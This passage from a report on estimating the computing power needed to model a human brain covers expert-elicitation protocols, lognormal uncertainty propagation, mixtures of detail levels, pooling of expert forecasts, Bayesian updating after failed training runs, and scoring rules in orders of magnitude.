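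This evidence supports performance weights for quantities similar to those in the calibration questions. The support is weaker for the brain's computing requirement, because experts disagree about it mainly on theory. A neuroscientist may estimate firing rates and cell counts very well and still be wrong about whether dendrites matter to thinking. Similarly, tournament participants who were more accurate on short-run questions did not lean towards any particular view of the long run.

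### The IDEA protocol

Cooke's experts can answer without ever talking to each other. The IDEA protocol, which the ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed in Australia, adds a discussion between two rounds of private answers. The name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the background material and answers alone.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The group looks for misunderstandings, compares evidence and asks why the extreme answers are extreme.
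3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private and is free to change nothing.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

When experts answer privately first, the most senior or talkative person cannot set the starting point for everyone else's estimates. The group does not have to agree, so nobody has to give up a minority view to finish the meeting.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 on 14 future events and measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The groups' combined answers almost always beat individuals' answers, and discussion improved them further, partly by removing ambiguities in the questions. Discussion could also remove ambiguities from the brain estimates. For example, a group would soon notice that one member had counted an update every millisecond and another only when a spike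 arrived, a difference that can change the result by a factor of 1,000.

### Morgan's cautions

Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, warned in his 2014 article *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* that elicitation is easy to do badly.

Morgan insists that experts give probabilities as numbers, because words such as "likely" are too vague. When members of an American scientific advisory committee gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. He also advises interviewers to ask for upper and lower limits before a best estimate, because people who give a best estimate first tend to set their limits too close to it. The interviewer should ask the expert to imagine how the true value could lie outside those limits.

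He thinks it is a mistake to average the answers of experts who hold different theories of how something works. If one group thinks that spikes and synapses are enough and another thinks that proteins matter, the average may describe a brain that neither group believes in. He would work out the consequences of each view separately and see whether the decision depends on which is right. For example, the neuroscientists' median answer about preserved brains, 41 per cent, falls between two clusters of answers.

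Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. A good protocol can take months to develop and test. He prefers long in-person interviews to questionnaires that experts fill in quickly on their own.

### A model questionnaire

The following questionnaire applies these lessons to the computing power needed to run a brain model. A study of training, or of AI systems that work by any method, would need its own questions.

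1. **The task.** Imagine a computer model of one healthy adult's brain that runs as fast as the brain does. For a year, it does that person's office job, including learning new duties, as well as the person would. It has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and its program is as efficient as its level of detail allows. Each addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP. The computing used to build the model doesn't count.
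2. **The level of detail.** What is the coarsest level at which the running model would succeed? Divide 100 per cent among groups of neurons, spiking neurons with simple synapses, neurons with detailed dendrites, models that also track molecules, and "no such model would work". If different parts of the brain need different levels, choose the one that would account for most of the computing.
3. **The amount.** For each level to which you gave at least 5 per cent, assume that it is the right one and write the FLOP/s needed as 10^x. Give a value of x that you think has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, then one with a 5 per cent chance of being too low, and last the value that is equally likely to be too high or too low.
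4. **Calibration.** Answer 20 further questions in the same form without looking anything up. Half are about neuroscience, such as the number of synapses in a newly mapped piece of tissue. Half are about computing, such as how many times slower than real time a certain brain simulation ran.
5. **Reasons.** Which evidence influenced you most, and where did your numbers for synapses and firing rates come from? What result in the next five years would change your median x by at least 1?

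An example shows why the level comes before the amount. Suppose an expert gives 60 per cent to simple spiking neurons, 30 per cent to detailed dendrites and 10 per cent to molecules. She sees a 5 per cent chance that the requirement exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s in the first case, a 50 per cent chance in the second and near certainty in the third. Her overall probability is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

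Of these 28 percentage points, 25 come from the possibility that simple neurons are not enough. Evidence about dendrites could therefore change her answer a lot, while arguments about firing rates would hardly change it. Nobody could have known this if she had given only a single range.

The analyst should choose calibration questions whose answers experts can't remember, such as measurements due for publication within a few months. Scoring the neuroscience and computing questions separately also makes sense, because an expert may know one field much better than the other.

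Choosing the experts needs as much care as writing the questions. A panel should include experts who start from simple models and experts who start from the full biology, such as retina specialists and people who simulate whole cells. It should also include molecular neuroscientists and engineers who build efficient networks. The organisers should find candidates through published work as well as recommendations, and report who declined and why.

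The last question in the list follows an experiment in which people who disagreed about AI risk looked for evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants from two camps, one that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and one that put it at 0.12 per cent. They worked together to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their beliefs the most. Similar questions about the brain might include how a living neuron behaves when researchers control all its inputs, or whether a simulated worm still behaves normally after researchers simplify its cells.

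### Problems that remain

Twenty calibration questions measure an expert's skill only roughly, and ten measure it less well. If experts give 90 per cent intervals for ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7 per cent chance that seven or fewer intervals will contain the true value. An overconfident expert whose intervals contain the true value only 70 per cent of the time in the long run has a 15 per cent chance that nine or ten will. Strict weights based on so few questions will sometimes favour the wrong expert.

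A panel can't supply evidence that none of its members has. Its experts have read the same papers, so adding more experts reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to. In the late 1990s, polling more people who shared Bostrom's and Kurzweil's high estimates of how often neurons fire would not have corrected those estimates. Lennie's energy calculation gave a strong reason to lower them.

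## How should the uncertainty be expressed as a distribution?

A range such as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s doesn't show how likely each part of it is, or how likely the true value is to lie outside it. A probability distribution shows both, so a forecaster can use it to estimate the chance that a given computer is fast enough. To build one, the forecaster has to decide how the inputs vary together, how much to trust the formula that connects them, and what to do when experts disagree.

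### From ranges to a distribution

The formula for the computing that synapses need can serve as an illustration:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic event

The mechanistic method used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per event. Suppose that each range is a 90 per cent interval, with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below it and a 5 per cent chance that it is above. Carlsmith did not present his ranges as 90 per cent intervals, so the results below are an example, not his view. Suppose also that each input is lognormal, which means that its exponent (the x in 10^x) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

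Multiplying the inputs adds their exponents, so the exponent of the result also follows a bell curve. Its median is the sum of the three medians, 14.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 15, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. If the inputs are independent, a high value of one will often meet a low value of another, and the result varies less than one might expect. The half-widths of the intervals then combine by their squares:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.22

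The 90 per cent interval therefore runs from 10^13.78 to 10^16.22, or about 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The standard deviation is 1.22 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.74 orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the three low figures together, and then the three high ones, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17. If the inputs are independent, that range would contain the true value more than 99 per cent of the time. It is a 90 per cent interval only if the inputs are perfectly correlated, so that all three are high together or low together.

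| How the inputs vary together | 90% interval (FLOP/s) | Width (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses and firing rate exactly opposed | 10^14 to 10^16 | 2 |
| All independent | 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 | 2.4 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 2 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 | 3.3 |
| All perfectly correlated | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 |

The median is 10^15 in every row. We have some reason to expect the opposed case, because a brain with more synapses has less energy available for each spike. But an analyst who tends to choose high values will probably do so for all three inputs, which makes the errors positively correlated.

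Published estimates can also supply the input ranges. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) did this for the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect. They drew a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times. The published totals spanned 11 orders of magnitude, but the recombined totals had a lower tail spanning more than 30 orders of magnitude.

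The method also gives a wider range than the published totals when applied to the brain. The published estimates that multiply a synapse count by a rate range from 10^14 to 10^17 events per second. Combining Freitas's synapse count with Tegmark's rate gives 10^13, and combining Mead's synapse count with Kurzweil's rate gives 2 × 10^18. However, the method treats outdated inputs, such as Kurzweil's rate, like any others.

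### Why the mean misleads

The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, because a few enormous values pull it up. If the standard deviation is s orders of magnitude,

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²)

In the example with independent inputs, the mean is about 4 times the median. If the standard deviation were two orders of magnitude, the mean would be about 40,000 times the median, and there would be a 99 per cent chance that the true value was below the mean. In the recombined Drake estimates, the mean is 53 million civilisations and the median is 100, with a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one.

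Averages of this kind can give conflicting answers. Suppose a computer performs 10^18 FLOP/s, and the computing power needed for one digital mind has a median of 10^15 FLOP/s and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The median number of minds the computer can run is 1,000. Dividing its speed by the mean requirement gives 0.025 minds, but the mean number of minds is 40 million, because the requirement might be very low. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ by a factor of 1.6 billion.

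A single best guess leaves out the uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. Setting every factor to its middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of about 4 × 10^−44 that the galaxy has no intelligent life, while letting the factors vary over their full ranges gives 21 per cent.

A median, an interval and the chances that particular computers are fast enough are more useful than a mean. The mean is the right figure for someone who has to pay for however much computing proves necessary, at a fixed price per FLOP, but hardly anyone is in that position, since a buyer can give up if the total cost is too high. If the inputs are independent, the formula gives a 9 per cent chance that 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed of one V100, is enough, and a 91 per cent chance that 10^16 FLOP/s is.

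### Could one bell curve cover everything?

These probabilities assume that the formula is right and only its inputs are uncertain. A forecaster might try to allow for errors in the formula by widening the bell curve. We can test this approach against two of Carlsmith's summary judgements. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

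If the statements are read as exact figures, the median is 10^15 and the 90th percentile is 10^21. In a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is 6 ÷ 1.28, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. The distribution is symmetrical, so its lower tail is as long as its upper one. The 5th percentile is therefore near 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, which is lower than anything in Carlsmith's study supports and 500 times less than an image classifier needs to label ten pictures a second.

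His statements are only limits, so a narrower curve also satisfies them. With a median of 10^15 and a standard deviation of two orders, the chance of needing more than 10^21 is about 0.1 per cent. But his appendix gives more detailed probabilities, and these do not fit a narrow curve either. They concern the smallest computing power for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse:

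- below 10^13 FLOP/s, about 15 per cent
- 10^13 to 10^15, about 30 per cent
- 10^15 to 10^17, about 30 per cent
- 10^17 to 10^21, about 20 per cent
- above 10^21, about 5 per cent

If we spread the probability evenly over the exponents within each band, the median is about 2 × 10^15, close to his best guess of 10^15. A bell curve with this median and his probability below 10^13 puts only 0.6 per cent above 10^21, about an eighth of what he gives, so his distribution has a longer tail on the high side.

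The appendix gives a 45 per cent probability that at most 10^15 FLOP/s is needed, while his summary statement gives more than half. The two figures are consistent because the summary statement covers any method of performing the tasks, including methods that need less computing power than modelling every neuron.

### Mixing levels of detail

Carlsmith puts only 60 per cent of his probability between 10^13 and 10^17, although that range would contain over 99 per cent if the formula were right and its inputs independent. He puts the rest outside the range because the formula could fail. For example, one operation might stand for several spikes, or synapses might need updating every millisecond. He keeps 5 per cent above 10^21 despite physical arguments against values that high, partly because those arguments and the experts who make them may be wrong.

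A mixture can represent such possibilities separately. The forecaster makes one distribution for each level of detail that might be enough, gives each level a weight, and adds them up:

P(requirement below x) = Σ weight of level × P(requirement below x if that level is right)

The weights in this example are invented. The second row uses the formula with independent inputs. The last two medians come from calculations for neurons with a thousand active branches and for simulations that track small molecules. The median for groups of neurons is a guess.

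| Coarsest level that is enough | Weight | Median (FLOP/s) | Standard deviation (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 15% | 10^12 | 1 |
| Spiking neurons with simple synapses | 55% | 10^15 | 0.74 |
| Neurons with detailed dendrites | 25% | 10^18 | 1 |
| Models that also track molecules | 5% | 10^25 | 1 |

| FLOP/s | Formula alone | Mixture | Carlsmith's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 0.4% | 13% | 15% |
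| 10^13 to 10^15 | 49.6% | 30% | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 49.6% | 31% | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 0.4% | 21% | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | almost 0 | 5% | 5% |

The mixture resembles Carlsmith's figures because its weights could be chosen freely, so the match is not evidence for either. Unlike the mixture, his definition excludes models that summarise groups of neurons, so his lowest 15 per cent must come from other simplifications. The example does show that a few simple curves can produce a long upper tail without an absurdly long lower one.

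The mixture's median is about 2 × 10^15, nearly the same as for the formula alone. Its mean is about 7 × 10^24, almost entirely because of the 5 per cent weight on molecules. A forecaster who accepts that the brain's energy supply rules out requirements much above 10^21 would lower or remove the molecular part.

The ends of an interval can depend heavily on small weights. If the forecaster gives molecules a weight of 4 per cent and dendrites 26, the 95th percentile is 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the weights are 6 and 24 per cent, it is 10^24 FLOP/s. Nobody can judge weights to within two percentage points, so it is better to report the chance of exceeding fixed values such as 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP/s, which differs by only a point or two between these two sets of weights.

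### Two experts who disagree

Suppose expert A's distribution has a median of 10^15 FLOP/s, expert B's has a median of 10^21, and both have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The linear pool averages their probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of their densities, which is the same as multiplying the densities and taking the square root. It then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

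| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^16 | 84% | almost 0 | 42% | 2% |
| 10^17 to 10^19 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 68% |
| Above 10^20 | almost 0 | 84% | 42% | 2% |

The linear pool keeps both peaks, while the logarithmic pool has a single peak at 10^18, a value that both experts thought very unlikely. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a requirement below 10^16 would act very differently on the linear pool's 42 per cent chance than on the logarithmic pool's 2 per cent.

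Neyman (2024), however, gives an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* in which the logarithmic pool is clearly better than the linear pool. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and the other under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives almost no probability to the bed he checked and about 50 per cent to each of the others. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed only 50 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives it 95 per cent, because a very low probability from either expert greatly lowers the pooled probability for that expert's bed.

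Whether the brain resembles the beds depends on why the experts give low probabilities. If A has good evidence against very high requirements and B has good evidence against very low ones, the truth probably lies between them. But if each starts from a different theory of what neurons do, their low probabilities are little evidence about the middle. One theory is probably closer to the truth, and the linear pool keeps both possibilities.

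Confidence also affects the two rules differently. If B's standard deviation were three orders of magnitude instead of one, the logarithmic pool would peak at about 4 × 10^15, much closer to A, because it gives narrower distributions more influence. If A's distribution is narrow only because A is overconfident, as experts often are, that extra influence is undeserved. If either expert gives a value zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the other expert thinks.

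### What the theory says about the two rules

Statisticians have tried to choose between the rules by asking how a combined opinion should behave. One test is whether updating on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating after. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains this property, called "external Bayesianality". Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool has this property.

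For example, suppose researchers prove that the requirement exceeds 10^16 FLOP/s, and we want the chance that it is below 10^17. If A and B each update on the proof and we then average their probabilities, we get 43 per cent. If we average first and then update, we get 12 per cent, because A thought the result unlikely and so loses influence. The logarithmic pool gives 14 per cent in either order. Anyone using the linear pool should therefore combine the experts before updating, so that an expert who predicted the evidence badly loses influence.

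The linear pool passes a different test, because its probabilities don't depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Neyman pools two forecasts for three outcomes, one of 60, 36 and 4 per cent and one of 75, 5 and 20 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 75, 15 and 10 per cent. Suppose these are two experts' forecasts of whether the level of detail needed is simple neurons, detailed dendrites or molecules. The logarithmic pool then gives a 25 per cent probability that more than simple neurons are needed. If the experts had instead been asked about "more than simple neurons" as a single outcome, they would have given it 40 and 25 per cent, and the logarithmic pool would have given 32 per cent. The linear pool gives 32.5 per cent either way.

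*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result by O'Hagan and colleagues that no formula can pass both tests. It also reports that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, objected that the tests were too strict, because a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one.

The logarithmic pool has a slightly better record in practice than the linear pool. Neyman cites work by Satopää and colleagues in which it performed very well on real forecasts, typically better than the linear pool. He also notes that simple averaging often beats more elaborate methods, which tend to fit past data too closely. These comparisons need questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about which method to use in a dispute about what neurons compute.

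The right way to combine experts' estimates also depends on how much their evidence overlaps. In Neyman's example, two people start by giving a coin of unknown bias a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Each sees it land heads once and raises their estimate to two thirds. The right combined estimate is two thirds if they saw the same toss, but three quarters if they saw different tosses, because there is then twice as much evidence. Forecasters therefore sometimes push a pooled forecast further from the starting point, which they call extremizing. Brain experts' evidence overlaps heavily, so there is little reason to extremize their pooled estimate.

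An analyst can also give the experts unequal weights. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) explores two automatic ways of choosing weights for a logarithmic pool. One makes the combined distribution as uncertain as possible, and the other keeps it as close as possible to the individual distributions. With two bell curves of different widths, the first method gives all the weight to the wider one, so the more confident expert's estimate is ignored. Weights based on tests of past accuracy are better justified.

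A sensible compromise is to use each rule where its assumptions are most plausible. The analyst can average the experts' weights for the levels of detail, since these weights express competing theories. Within each level, the analyst can combine the experts' estimates with the logarithmic pool, since experts who disagree about quantities such as firing rates may well have different evidence. The result is a mixture with a separate component for each level of detail.

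### Updating when a threshold has passed

A forecaster may get new evidence after making a distribution. Suppose the distribution for the training requirement has a median of 10^30 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and a company then uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest run of 2025, without producing the system. The base-10 logarithm of 5 × 10^26 is 26.7, which is 1.1 standard deviations below the median of 30, so the forecaster had given a 14 per cent chance that this much would be enough.

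If the run was a fair test, that 14 per cent drops to zero and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion. The median rises by half an order of magnitude, to about 3 × 10^30. One failed run far below the median therefore changes the forecast only moderately.

A run can also fail because the company used the wrong algorithm. Let q be the chance that the run would have succeeded if 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for the right algorithm, and let P be the 14 per cent. After the failure,

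chance that 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough = P × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − P × q)

| q | Chance that it is enough | New median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.3 × 10^30 |
| 50% | 7% | 1.8 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.1 × 10^30 |
| 0% | 14% | 10^30 |

Nobody has written an algorithm that learns as the brain does, so q may be close to zero, in which case a failed run hardly changes the forecast. Repeating the run does not help much either, because each run with the same approach mostly tests the same algorithm again.

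The training run's compute must also be measured in the same units as the distribution. If the distribution describes the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, the 2025 run is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. With q at 100 per cent, the run's failure would then remove 37 per cent of the distribution instead of 14 per cent, and the median would rise to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

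*GATE* has an optional feature that updates in the all-or-nothing way. The user specifies several curves, each showing what share of work AI could automate with a given amount of computing, and gives each a probability. The curves are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off. Suppose three equally likely curves level off at 30, 60 and 100 per cent. The probabilities stay the same until AI has automated more than 30 per cent of tasks, because the curves are identical up to there. The model then discards the first curve and gives the other two a probability of 50 per cent each. It also treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computing, so it cannot represent a method that nobody has tried.

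A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If a machine performs the whole task with 10^16 FLOP/s, the probability of every requirement above that figure falls to zero, and that range held nearly all of expert B's probability.

### Scoring in orders of magnitude

Forecasts that span many orders of magnitude should be scored by their error in the exponent. Suppose the true value is 10^18 FLOP/s. Forecasts of 10^12 and 10^15 both miss by almost exactly 10^18 FLOP/s, so they look equally bad, and a forecast of 3 × 10^18 looks worse because it misses by twice as much. The errors in the exponent are 6, 3 and about 0.5, so the third forecast scores best.

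The wrong scale also changes what an honest expert should report. Neyman describes a general result, which covers squared errors, that an expert minimises the expected penalty by reporting the mean of his distribution. If that distribution is lognormal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, he does best to report his median when the penalty uses squared errors in the exponent, but 40,000 times his median when it uses squared errors in FLOP/s.

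For whole distributions, a common choice is the logarithmic score:

score = ln(probability density at the true exponent)

The density here is the probability per order of magnitude. A higher score is better, and the rule rewards honest reports. The two experts and their pools would score as follows:

| True requirement (FLOP/s) | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
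| 10^15 | −0.9 | −18.9 | −1.6 | −5.4 |
| 10^18 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −0.9 |
| 10^21 | −18.9 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −5.4 |

The linear pool never scores more than 0.7 below the better expert. The logarithmic pool beats the two experts' average score by 4.5 in every row. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes this as a general property of the logarithmic pool, which under the logarithmic score guarantees the largest possible gain over trusting an expert picked at random. But an analyst who thinks one of the experts is nearly right will care more about the linear pool's guarantee of staying close to the better expert.

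The score penalises overconfidence heavily. An expert who gives zero probability to the true value scores minus infinity, and expert A would score −18.9 if B were right. A wider distribution scores slightly lower if its centre is right, but much higher if its centre is wrong. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude instead of one, A would score −4.0 if B were right and −2.0 if the requirement was 10^15.

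Nobody may ever observe the exact requirement, so forecasters may only be able to score the probability that a given computing power is enough. After a success at 10^16 FLOP/s, the linear pool would score ln(0.42), or −0.9, and the logarithmic pool ln(0.023), or −3.8. However, if only successes count, forecasters would do best by always predicting a very low requirement. The organisers would therefore have to fix the task, the computing power and the date beforehand, ask for the probability that someone succeeds, and score failures too.

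### Finding the input that matters most

The squared half-widths used to combine the intervals also show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. In the formula, they are 0.25 for the number of synapses, 0.25 for the firing rate and 1 for the FLOP per event. The FLOP per event accounts for two thirds of the total, so it is the one to study first. The table shows how the uncertainty would change if researchers learned an input exactly.

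| Input that researchers learn exactly | Width of the 90% interval (orders) | Expected gain in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | – |
| Number of synapses | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| Firing rate | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| Both of these | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| FLOP per event | 1.4 | 0.55 |

Even a perfect count of synapses would hardly narrow the interval. Sandberg and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Drake equation. They put the uncertainty about the rate of star formation at less than one order of magnitude and the uncertainty about how often life begins at 200 or more, so better data on star formation can't noticeably narrow the estimate.

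The expected gain in score measures how much a finding is worth to a forecaster, which lets us compare very different kinds of research. In the mixture, learning which level of detail is right would raise the expected score by about 1.0, roughly ten times as much as learning the exact number of synapses in the formula. But counting synapses is easier than finding the right level of detail, so it might still be worth doing if it costs much less.

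Which finding matters most also depends on the decision. Ruling out models that track molecules would cut the mixture's standard deviation from 3.0 to 2.1 orders of magnitude, because their median is far from the others. But it would raise the probability that 10^16 FLOP/s is enough only from 66 to 69 per cent, while ruling out detailed dendrites would raise it to 87 per cent. Someone who wants to know whether 10^16 FLOP/s is enough should therefore fund experiments on dendrites.
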